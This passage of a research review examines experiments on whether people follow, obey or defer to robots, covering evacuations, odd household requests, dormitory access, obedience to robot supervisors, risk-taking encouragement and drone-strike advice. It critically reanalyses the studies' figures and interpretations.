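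The researchers report that participants take the danger seriously and behave much as people did in earlier experiments in real buildings, but they don't say what share of participants followed the robot. They also cite two of their own studies as real-world evidence that people follow robots that have made errors. One is the 2016 fire experiment, but the other, the 2020 study of explanations, took place in a simulation with animated characters.

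### Later evacuations with a physical robot

Wagner argued in his 2021 review that experiments with real robots should support any results from simulations. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment with 14 people aged 20 to 65. A remotely controlled robot led each participant to a cubicle to read a paper, and after four minutes the experimenters set off smoke alarms without warning. The robot then tried to lead the participant to a more distant, unfamiliar exit, and 12 of the 14 followed it.

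The researchers wanted to record how people move behind a robot so that they could predict where an evacuee would go next. The robot made no mistake beforehand, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed it after one. With so few participants, the true following rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

The 14 were among 114 people the team recruited for several conditions. These 114 probably belong to the same project as the smoke-alarm experiment with 112 participants described above, so the two results should not count as separate confirmations. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) describe a similar experiment that had tested nearly 70 participants when they wrote. They planned further versions in which the robot would change direction midway, lead people through a closed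 door or tell them to shelter in place, and in which actors would ignore its directions. They did not mention a version in which the robot would make a mistake before the alarm.

In his review, Wagner found only one evacuation experiment by another group that used a physical robot and human participants (Boukas and colleagues, 2015). About 12% of evacuees followed the robot, far below the rates in Wagner's experiments. But the study was about using a robot to speed up a crowd's evacuation, and Wagner mentions no earlier mistake by the robot.

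A brief search found no independent replication of the 2016 experiment with a physical robot, and no study from 2024 to 2026 that repeated or contradicted the finding.

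## Odd requests and requests for access

In an evacuation, people have an obvious reason to follow a robot, because they want to get out. In other experiments, there is no danger, and the robot makes a questionable request that would damage property, invade someone's privacy or let an unknown machine into a locked building.

### Orange juice, letters and a laptop

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known of these experiments. Forty people aged 19 to 60 took part in the Robot House, a realistic home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. Each played a guest who had come to a friend's home to make lunch. The friend was out, and their robot received the guest. For some guests the robot worked correctly. For others it carried out a different command from the one they selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

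The robot then made four requests:

1. throw away a pile of unopened letters from the dining table;
2. pour orange juice into a plant;
3. pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe;
4. log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

Published accounts disagree about how many people complied. The University of Hertfordshire said in a press release that almost 90% of participants did (89.4%). That figure matches 143 of the robot's 160 requests, but it can't be a share of the 40 participants, since 35 of them would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022), report that 27 of the 40 poured the juice. If both figures are right, people refused only four of the other 120 requests, which involved the letters, the laptop and the password, so at least 36 of the 40 complied with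 each.

Booth and colleagues seem to have been mistaken when they wrote that none of Salem's participants carried out a task that breached digital privacy. Overall compliance exceeded 50%, which would have been impossible if everyone had refused both laptop requests. The Hertfordshire team's companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), also says that participants followed instructions that would have led to damaged property and breaches of privacy.

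Guests who met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Salem said in the press release that she had been convinced common sense would prevail, and was surprised that so few people questioned what they were doing.

The experiment provides only limited evidence that faults made no difference, because nearly everyone complied with three of the four requests, which left almost no room for a difference between the groups. Only the juice request could have revealed one. If each group had 20 people, 16 could have poured the juice for the correct robot and 11 for the faulty one (80% against 55%) without a statistically significant difference. The experiment rules out a collapse in compliance like those seen in some on-screen evacuations, but not a moderate drop.

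The faults were also only partly relevant to the requests. A guest deciding about the letters needed to know whether the friend wanted them thrown away. The robot's driving the wrong way was little evidence about that, but its carrying out the wrong command was more relevant, because a robot that misinterprets a guest's selection may have misinterpreted its owner too.

Salem and colleagues found that the nature of the task, such as whether its consequences could be undone, did significantly affect whether people complied. Of the 17 refusals implied by the figures above, 13 were of the juice request. Juice can't be removed from soil the way letters can be taken back out of a bin. However, the juice request was also the silliest and most plainly harmful of the four. Privacy complicates the comparison further, because a guest who logs out of an account still remembers what they read there. The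 experiment used too few requests to separate the effect of permanence from those of absurdity or visible damage.

A student replication at Carnegie Mellon University raises the same difficulty. Kannan, Yu and colleagues had a remotely controlled robot fetch an apple, a water bottle and dish soap, and then point to where each should go. People hesitated to put a full bottle of soap in the trash and often looked to the experimenters for confirmation. The students thought this was because the act seemed irrevocable to people, although anyone could have taken the soap out again. The reported averages suggest there were about three people per group, so the study adds little to the original beyond this observation.

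Salem's experiment may not have measured trust at all. Wagner and Arkin's definition requires that people put their own outcomes at risk, but here the absent friend, who was fictional, would have borne nearly all the loss. The guest risked at most an awkward conversation, and some participants said afterwards that they had complied because they were in an experiment. Someone who cared little about an imaginary plant could pour the juice without believing anything in particular about the robot.

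### Throwing away books for a robot in the room

An earlier experiment suggests that a robot's physical presence makes people more willing to carry out an odd request. In *The benefits of interactions with physically present robots over video-displayed agents* (2011), Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues had participants move books at the direction of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. Participants readily cooperated with ordinary requests in both cases, but they were more likely to follow a request to throw books away when the robot was in the room.

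Booth and colleagues cite this as evidence that people consider a robot more trustworthy when it is present. But a robot in the room may also be harder to refuse, and its gestures may be easier to understand. Any of these would help explain why people have followed faulty robots more readily in real corridors than in simulated ones. Refusal rates from on-screen studies may therefore overstate how often people would refuse a robot standing next to them.

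### A robot outside a locked dormitory

Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. On evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories whose entrances students open with a swipe card. As people approached, the robot asked, "Would you let me in?" If they ignored it and walked towards the door, it added, "Please!" A hidden operator controlled the robot, which could not get through unless someone held the door or pressed the button that opened it.

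Residents had reasons to refuse. Signs at each door told them not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. The university had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years. The robot carried a camera, so it could have invaded residents' privacy even if it did nothing else.

In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others it posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a fictional company with a real website, carrying a box of cookies from a local shop and saying it was making a delivery. The study covered 108 people in 72 encounters.

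| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people who were alone left the plain robot outside. One of them ran to fetch the security guard, and another backed away and used a different door. There is only weak evidence that the rest were being cautious about security. People worried about intruders should have been much more willing to let the robot out than in. People did let it out more often (40%) than in (19%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Many people said they did not know what the robot was for and saw no harm in leaving it alone, so some of the refusals may have been indifference.

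Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did, 71% of the time compared with 19%. This may be partly because a group needs only one member willing to hold the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of doing so, a pair would admit the robot about 34% of the time and a group of five about 65%. Both figures are below the observed 71%, and most groups in the study were pairs. But the individual rate comes from only 16 people. If it were really 40%, which the data do not rule out, pairs would reach 64% even if members did not influence each other. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by company or suppressed private doubts. Most groups did not discuss the decision aloud, which is consistent with that suggestion but does not establish it.

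The delivery disguise had the clearest effect, raising the share of individuals who admitted the robot from 19% to 76%, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot thought it was delivering cookies, and nobody gave uncertainty about its purpose as a reason for their decision. The disguise combined a box, branding and a spoken explanation, so the experiment cannot show which of them persuaded people. It is still better evidence about the effect of a robot's claimed purpose than the fire experiment, which never varied the robot's label.

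None of these cues showed that anyone had authorized the robot to enter. According to Robohub, only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. It repeated its request instead of answering, and that person's group let it in anyway.

### People who thought of a bomb

In 15 of the 72 encounters, participants said, either to the robot or in the interview afterwards, that it might be a bomb. They helped it through the door in 13 of those 15 encounters (87%), compared with 29 of the 57 (51%) in which nobody mentioned a bomb.

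These figures do not establish that suspicion made people more helpful. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interview may have contributed to it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, which could prompt them to list dangers. They asked people who had refused why they did so, and an answer such as "I was in a hurry" was enough. People in 18 encounters also declined the interview, so any thoughts they had of a bomb were recorded only if they mentioned them to the robot.

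The 13 cases are still hard to dismiss. Unless all of these people thought of a bomb only afterwards, some let a machine they considered a possible bomb into a residential building. They did not seem to the researchers to be joking. Booth and colleagues tentatively suggest that people assumed someone else, such as the security guard, would deal with the danger. People may also have thought a bomb very unlikely. With many lives at stake, the expected loss could still be large, so under the risk-based definition such a person may have overtrusted the robot despite identifying the danger correctly.

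The 19% and 76% don't show that people are more careless with robots than with other people, because there was no trial in which a human stranger made the same request at the same dormitories. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, but that was in 1999, when airport security was looser, and the setting was very different.

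### A delivery robot in a library

Washburn and colleagues tested how far people would go as a robot's apparent requests became more serious. They recruited students at a university library in Nevada to follow a remotely controlled robot and deliver the three packages it carried. The robot stopped first at a public help desk, then outside a common room that participants described as private, and finally in front of a door marked for emergencies only, with a warning that an alarm would sound.

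The robot waited in front of the emergency door for a minute in some trials and nudged the door in others, but nobody opened it. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it.

The robot in this apparent counterexample to the earlier findings never asked anyone to open the door. It only beeped on arrival, and participants who waited with it did not know what it needed. In a separate test at a different door, people understood that the robot needed to go through only when it said so in words. The researchers present the first result as a case in which people did not overtrust a robot, but it shows only that students did not guess at an unusual request and act on the guess. It does not show what they would have done if the robot had told them to open the door, as Salem's robot told people to pour the juice.

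The common-room trials are more informative. When the packages were unlabelled, nine of 11 individuals left theirs on the hallway floor and two went in. When the packages carried the name of the person whose office was inside, five of seven individuals went in, and some handed the package to the worker at his desk. All seven groups went in, with or without a label. As at the dormitories, people hesitated when alone but not in groups, and a visible purpose overcame much of the hesitation. However, the numbers are small, and the labelled trials came later, mostly in the week before final exams. The researchers also excluded ten trials in which people followed the robot but delivered nothing, so the published counts omit the least compliant participants.

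A second route tested what people noticed around them. It ended in a computer lab, beside another emergency exit. Participants noticed the exit in six of 14 trials when the robot used only sounds, and in none of six when it gave spoken instructions. Washburn and colleagues infer that an evacuation robot giving directions would probably keep people from noticing their surroundings. The fire experiment, where few participants noticed the exit sign, is consistent with this, but the difference between the two sets of trials on this route could be due to chance.

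### Disclosure, gambling and free gifts

Fraudsters often use harmless conversation to gain a person's confidence before asking for something valuable. Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot follow a similar sequence in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*. The robot asked people for personal information, offered help during a treasure hunt and then encouraged them to gamble their winnings. The researchers report that participants tended to disclose sensitive information, take the robot's suggestions and gamble.

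Unlike Salem's guests, these participants could lose something of their own, so the experiment comes closer to trust as Wagner and Arkin define it. The stakes were still modest, because the money was a prize they had just won. Accepting a bet is not necessarily a mistake, so whether the participants overtrusted the robot depends on the odds they faced and on what they took its encouragement to mean.

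People do not always trust or obey robots. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people rejected free gifts from a robot because they inferred bad intentions. In the same study, 21 people stole cookies from the robot, a small humanoid called Nao, while nobody stole from the human who took its place in other conditions. Nine people touched Nao uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. When Nao told them to stop, two left quickly, but most of the others were amused and kept touching it until experimenters had to intervene.

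These people had not agreed to do a task for the robot, and nobody visibly backed its instructions. The result can be quite different when a robot runs the session. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015) found that about half of people continued a tedious task on a robot's orders after saying they wanted to stop.

### Reversibility, harm and apparent legitimacy

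The table compares the main requests. Its figures for the dormitory and the library cover people who were alone, and its figures for the letters and the login are based on the reconstruction above.

| Request | Can the person undo it? | Who would bear the harm? | Apparent purpose | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour juice into a plant | No | Absent friend | None | 27 of 40 |
| Throw away letters | Yes, until someone empties the bin | Absent friend | None | At least 36 of 40 |
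| Log in to a laptop | Only in part | Absent friend | Finding a recipe | At least 36 of 40 |
| Admit a plain robot | Only before it does harm | All residents | None | 3 of 16 |
| Admit a delivery robot | Only before it does harm | All residents | Delivering food | 16 of 21 |
| Take an unlabelled package into a private room | Yes | Room's occupants | Unclear | 2 of 11 |
| Take a named package into the same room | Yes | Room's occupants | Delivery to a named person | 5 of 7 |

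Apparent legitimacy has the strongest support, because Booth and colleagues varied it while keeping the door, the request and the possible harm the same. In the library, too, a name on the package was associated with a large change in behaviour. In a related finding from Saunderson and Nejat's written scenarios, people were more willing to do favours for a familiar robot than for an unfamiliar one.

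The evidence that reversibility affects compliance comes from comparing requests that also differed in other ways. Reversibility probably matters, but it cannot be the main reason for the differences across experiments. Most students would not take in an unlabelled package, even though they could easily have retrieved it from the common room. Most people did admit a robot when it had cookies, even though it might have carried a bomb and letting it in could have had permanent consequences.

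None of these experiments varied who would bear the harm while keeping the request the same. Guests in Salem's study risked a friend's property and mostly complied, whereas students who met the plain robot alone shared in the danger and mostly refused. Greater caution when people are at risk themselves could explain this difference, but not why residents let in the delivery robot, which posed the same danger to them.

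Legitimacy may still explain why guests complied with the request to throw away the unopened letters, even though there was no evident reason for the request. The robot belonged to the friend whose home they were visiting, so they could assume that the friend had told it what to do. The plain robot at the dormitory, by contrast, had no known owner. But a household robot that had misheard its owner would look as legitimate as one that had heard correctly, so a guest who judged only by whose robot it was could not catch the error.

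## Orders, risk-taking and life-or-death advice from robots

The robots at the dormitory and in the Hertfordshire house made requests that took about a minute to carry out. A robot supervisor can press people again after they refuse, and a robot adviser can question decisions they have already made. People have resisted robots that gave orders more than they resisted human experimenters. They have resisted much less when a robot offered an opinion on something they were unsure about.

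### Renaming files for a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), by Derek Cormier, Gem Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba, reports an early obedience experiment with a robot. Participants changed the endings of hundreds of image file names from "jpg" to "png" by hand. According to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords*, the experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, and both were called Jim. The man wore a lab coat. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the researchers told participants that it was an advanced artificial intelligence that the engineering department was testing.

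Participants heard twice that they could quit at any time. If they tried to stop, Jim urged them to go on, and the robot added emphatic hand gestures. The session ended after a fifth objection or after 80 minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of participants obeyed the man and 46% obeyed the robot.

With the robot in charge, more than half of the participants got out of the task, and the man kept nearly twice as many people at work. Press reports focused on the 46% who kept working for the robot, which is a high figure for a toy-sized machine with no power over anyone. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, suggested that robots may eventually take on some of a manager's simpler tasks, though on these figures they would be weak managers.

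Some participants argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work before giving in. The researchers also noticed that people might think the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual, or might see a person as the real authority, in which case those who carried on were obeying the university rather than the robot.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, followed this up with experiments that compared a robot in charge with a human, an openly remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants carried on when a robot told them to. The 2015 paper mentioned earlier reported the same result, but it seems to describe the same research and so is not separate confirmation. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and suggested that its perceived authority might matter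 more.

### A coach that asked for more practice

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports two experiments that measured obedience by how many minutes people kept practising a task. Sixty students and 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave them feedback. They believed they could move on to a test when they felt ready, but there was no test. Whenever they pressed a button to advance, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to go on giving what they believed were electric shocks.

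The first prompt was "Please continue with practice." The fourth was "Your performance is sufficient. However, it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice." A fifth press of the button ended the session. The researchers made up the scores on the screen and always set them slightly above the pass mark, so participants had good reason to think they had practised enough.

The coach was either a woman, a Nao or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). The experiment with cadets also used Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table shows the average time participants kept practising after they first asked to stop.

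| Coach | Students | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | – | 7.8 minutes |

Anyone could easily refuse by pressing the button five times in a row, but only two of the students did so straight away, both with the Roomba. The students' times may be too low, because the researchers excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour, and those who kept giving in to the coach were the most likely to run out of time.

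Cadets learn to follow orders, but they obeyed the robots for no longer than the students did. They stayed longer with the human coach, although the researchers did not test that difference. The coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were in their first year, so her rank, which the robots lacked, may have helped.

### In charge or assisting

In a 2021 experiment at the University of Toronto, Saunderson and Nejat compared two roles for the same robot. Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, tried to influence 32 people aged 18 to 41 as they worked on attention and memory tasks. Pepper was the experimenter for half of them and assisted a human experimenter for the other half. Saunderson told Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that he was not in the room when Pepper was the experimenter.

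Pepper was less persuasive when it was in charge. It was also less persuasive when it threatened a fine for wrong answers than when it offered money for right ones. According to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, participants called the authoritative Pepper "creepy" and "inhuman". Saunderson suggested in the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. Men seemed more averse to the authoritative robot than women did.

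This is compatible with the Manitoba result. The Manitoba robot kept half of its participants at a boring task while in charge, but it might have been more persuasive as an assistant, which the study didn't test. The Toronto participants may have disliked taking orders from a robot, or they may have given its suggestions more weight when a person was visibly responsible for it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the robot assistant differed from the robot experimenter in both respects. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since each group had only about 16 people.

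Other evidence also suggests that robots get their authority from people. Chang, Rea and colleagues observe in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025) that in the Manitoba experiments and others like them, a human researcher first had to introduce the robot as an experimenter or a coach. They also describe an android built to look like a famous professor, which got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box, but only if they knew what the professor had achieved. Passers-by have ignored a robot without such backing when it asked them to keep a safe distance from each other.

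Chang and colleagues wanted a robot that people would obey without an introduction. They asked 11 researchers how they keep participants from suspecting that someone is controlling a robot, and then had the robot Pepper do the opposite. It held open-ended conversations, paused for irregular lengths of time, moved unevenly and noticed what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment, 942 people watched videos of Pepper and received requests from it. The analysis indicated that this behaviour made people comply more, even though they thought the robot had less authority. One possible reason, which the researchers had in mind from the start, is that the robot seemed either very capable or secretly human. Because the experiment used videos, it is unclear whether a robot in the same room would have the same effect.

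### Encouragement to take risks

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had Pepper comment on a decision that people found hard to judge, whereas the file-renaming robot had asked people to do something they clearly did not want to do. The participants, 180 psychology students (154 of them women), each pumped up 30 balloons on a computer screen, earning a penny a pump. They could bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst first they lost what they had earned on it. Some played alone, and some played beside a Pepper that gave the instructions and then stayed silent. The rest played beside a Pepper that made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 pumps or a balloon burst.

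The median number of pumps was 23% higher with the encouraging robot than for people playing alone, and the median number of bursts was 38% higher. The silent robot made almost no difference to either.

Hanoch and colleagues discuss this as a possible danger, but the encouraged players also earned about 20% more. The rules of the game explain why. A balloon was about equally likely to burst at any point up to the 128th pump, so a player who planned to stop after n pumps would keep the money with probability 1 − n/128 and could expect to earn

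n × (1 − n/128) pence.

Average earnings are highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence, compared with about 23 pence at 30 pumps and 30 pence at 50. Someone who stopped before 50 was usually being too cautious, and a robot that urged them on was giving good advice. The experiment shows that a robot can influence how much risk people take, but it does not show overreliance, because the advice was right more often than not.

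The researchers were also concerned that the encouraged players did not become more careful after a burst. People playing alone cut their pumps by about a fifth on the next balloon, while people with the encouraging robot pumped at least as much as before. But players with the silent robot did not cut back significantly either, so the encouragement may not have been the cause. The program also set each balloon's bursting point at random, so players could learn little from one burst about the next balloon.

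Four years later, a team that included three of the original researchers did not replicate the effect of encouragement. In *Robots to the Rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 students who played alone, with an encouraging Pepper or with a discouraging one. The encouraged group pumped about 4% less than the group without a robot, with a margin of error from about 14% less to about 8% more, which excludes an increase as large as the one in 2021. This time the students played for raffle tickets instead of cash, and those who played alone described themselves as more willing to take risks, which could have hidden some of the robot's influence.

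People who heard discouraging remarks such as "I think you are risking too much" pumped about 37% less than those who played alone, and they earned significantly less. Gummerum and colleagues present this as a promising way to reduce dangerous behaviour, but in this game it was bad advice. They also cite an earlier study with on-screen human and robot characters, in which discouragement reduced risk-taking and encouragement had no significant effect. It seems easier for a robot to make people more cautious than to make them bolder, at least when only pennies are at stake. A guide robot that wrongly told people to stay where they were might therefore be as hard to resist as one that led them the wrong way, although nobody in these experiments was in danger.

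### Advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, raised the imagined stakes much further by having participants play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as an enemy or civilian site. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which type of site it was and how confident they were, and then heard a robot's opinion. They could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

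The robot said it could process images but could make mistakes, and stressed that the decision was the participant's. It disagreed at random with half of the participants' answers, and participants never learned which answers had been correct. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and most said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 people online.

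| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The loss of accuracy applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Final accuracy would have been about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second if the other half of the trials were included.

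The first experiment's figures imply that people dropped about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they kept some sense of when they had been right. The second experiment's figures are not quite consistent. If people changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, as the paper reports, their accuracy after a disagreement should have been at least 45%, so the 41.3% figure should be read with some caution.

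The robot was right half of the time, no better than chance. Participants therefore trusted it more than its reliability warranted, but they were not necessarily foolish to do so. As with the guide robot and the exit sign, the more reliable side of a disagreement is more likely to be right, so someone who feels they are almost guessing should switch to the opinion of any adviser they think is reasonably good. Participants who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, and those who kept them at about 66. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

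Participants could hardly have worked out from 12 trials that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have, since it disagreed with them so often. If a participant is right 72% of the time, a robot that is right 90% of the time would agree with them on about 68% of trials, or eight out of 12, and a random robot would agree on six. Six agreements would be only about twice as likely with the random robot as with the good one. A participant who thought they were right 55% of the time would expect the good robot to agree on only 54% of trials, and could not have told the two apart.

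Participants' mistake was to assume from the outset that the robot was competent, with little evidence that it was. People do adjust when they can see a robot's errors. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes a Drexel University experiment in which Pepper's mistakes reduced both trust and reliance, and expressive gestures did not make up for them.

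Agreement from the robot also had an effect, raising people's confidence by about 16 points in both experiments even though its opinions were random. No group received random opinions from a human partner, so the experiments cannot show whether people deferred to the robot more than they would have to another person.

### How human the robot looked

Holbrook and colleagues expected a humanlike robot to have more influence, but the effect was slight. In their second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. The figure was 68.9% for a machine with a camera and no human features that said the same things, and 65.1% when the same machine gave its opinions in a text box. The small difference seems to have come more from the conversation than from the body.

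In their first experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the humanoid was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen. This seems to conflict with the study in which people were more willing to throw away books when the robot was physically present. But the estimate from the first experiment was imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The students in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* practised for longer with a coach in the room than with one on video (15.6 minutes against 11.7), but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The same research found no advantage for a humanoid over a vacuum cleaner, or for a robot of human height over a small one.

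Appearance might still matter in other tasks. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people already expect machines to classify images well, and that a humanlike face could matter more when the advice is about someone's intentions.

### Backing, uncertainty and the cost of refusing

People in the file-renaming experiment knew they wanted to stop, and the robot could only insist that they continue because it had no information that could have changed their minds. Holbrook's participants did not know the answer and wanted help. This difference probably explains much of why more than half of the people in the first experiment quit, while Holbrook's participants changed most of the answers their robot questioned. The confidence ratings support this explanation, because participants who were unsure changed their answers more often than those who were sure, even though the robot was the same. Uncertainty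 does not explain the Toronto result, because both groups did the same tasks and only the robot's position differed.

How hard it is to refuse seems to matter more for orders than for advice. People had to object five times to the Manitoba robot, which argued back, before they could get away from it. In the drone decisions, the text-box version had nearly as much influence as the talking humanoid. It should have had much less if people were changing their answers because contradicting a robot felt awkward, so they apparently changed them because they thought the robot might be right. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of refusing while keeping everything else the same.

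The person or organization behind the robot could matter in either role. Their backing can make an order legitimate, and it can also suggest that advice is sound, since a university would not normally supply a partner that guesses at random. Someone who meets a guide robot in a smoky corridor is unsure of the way and has nobody to argue with, and the robot has a reputable institution behind it. Their situation is more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of the file renamers, so they could follow the robot without seeing it as an authority figure.

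## Whether following a robot shows trust in it

People can follow a robot without trusting it. They may be polite, curious or used to doing as they are told, they may want to finish the study, or they may not believe the danger is real. An experiment that records only where people went cannot distinguish these reasons from a belief that the robot will reduce their risk.

Evacuation researchers often treat following a robot as trusting it. Nayyar and Wagner tested whether people would follow a robot or a crowd moving the other way, and described this as finding out which of the two people trust. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) held that following a robot's directions in an emergency requires trust, though he accepted that fight-or-flight instincts may influence the decision.

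Motives can be mixed even in a simple game. In some of the online maze experiments, Wagner and colleagues asked players what mattered most to them. The bonus was most important to 53%, finishing the study quickly to 24%, and enjoyment to 23%. The researchers also describe the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another catches them. Someone may lean back only because they feel unable to refuse in front of others, but an onlooker would still interpret it as trust.

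### Asking people why they would comply

In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would comply with a robot and avoided asking whether they trusted it. They criticize the 2016 fire experiment for asking participants afterwards whether following the robot meant they trusted it, because the question may have suggested the answer. Of those participants, 81% said yes. Wagner and colleagues partly share this doubt because they think participants inferred their answer from what they had just done.

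The three pilot studies in *More Than Trust* used the same scenarios, in which a person meets an unfamiliar robot and has no time to get to know it.

- Fire: an alarm is sounding, and the robot says that this is not a drill and asks the person to follow it to the assembly point.
- Identity card: the robot asks for a driving licence or other identification and tells the person to put it on the robot's back.
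- Cable: the robot says that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable immediately.

In one study, 46 people at a university watched videos of two robots making these requests, then explained in interviews whether they would comply. The robots were TIAGo, which has a partly humanlike body, and the Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In another study, 50 people recruited online said whether they would comply in each scenario, then answered again assuming that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or a security guard, had deployed the robot.

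| Scenario | TIAGo on video | Turtlebot on video | Online, no specialist | Online, specialist deployed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 93% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Identity card | 25% | 38% | 26% | 38% |
| Cable | 66% | 88% | 32% | 44% |

These figures are stated intentions from people who did not actually smell smoke or hand over a card. The answers about the cable show how unstable such intentions can be. Most of the people who watched the videos said they would unplug it, but only a third of the online participants said so. The two groups were made up of different kinds of people and encountered the request in different ways, so either difference could explain the gap.

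Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that the robot's form affected compliance. If each of the 46 people watched two videos, the percentages match groups of 14 to 16, which are too small to establish any single difference between the robots. The differences between scenarios are much larger.

The interviews are more informative than the percentages. Some people thought TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, which they saw as an advantage in a fire. Others would comply with the Turtlebot because it was cute and unthreatening. People also made up purposes for the robot. One assumed that a robot asking for identification was checking that visitors were supposed to be there, and another was ready to listen because the robot reminded them of those in Star Wars. The researchers suspect that people may have invented such stories to justify a decision they had already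 made or wanted to make.

A specialist's involvement made a modest difference. The paper reports that in every scenario it persuaded more than 20% of those who had refused, but the net change was 6 of 37 refusers for the card (16%) and 6 of 34 for the cable (18%). Only three people had refused in the fire scenario. Participants also rated what would reassure them about whoever was responsible for the robot. For the fire, 40 of the 50 gave a high rating to an organization that specialized in evacuation robots, 36 to a good reputation and 18 to non-profit status. A few became more suspicious because the assurance reminded them that someone could have programmed the robot to say anything.

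In the remaining study, another 50 people ranked six ways the robot could back up its request. For the fire, the most common first choice was for the robot to repeat the instruction. Only 12 people chose this, though the paper calls them a majority, and 11 chose having the robot point to the fire evacuation notice. A flat statement that the assembly point guaranteed safety had a better average rank than either. Repetition also came first for the cable, with 14 people. For the identity card, 15 people preferred an explanation that the robot was selecting people at random. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the scenario caused these differences.

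Many participants wanted the robot to be brief, especially in a fire, where one thought statistics would be irrelevant. Repeating an instruction provides no evidence that it is correct. People who preferred repetition may already have trusted the robot or may just have wanted to get moving, and their rankings do not show which.

### Risk without a choice

Weerawardhana and colleagues take from Lee and See the idea that trust involves a risky choice, so a person must feel both at risk and free to refuse. They argue that the fire scenario does not meet these conditions because the danger is so great that people feel they have no choice. One participant wrote, "my only option is to follow". The cable scenario does not meet them either, since people could easily refuse but saw little risk. Only the identity card scenario combined risk with choice, and most people refused to hand over the card.

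Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may lead people to fix on the most obvious route, which in their own experiment was the one the robot pointed to. Many participants never noticed the exit sign, so the researchers accept that it is "open to debate" whether trust was involved.

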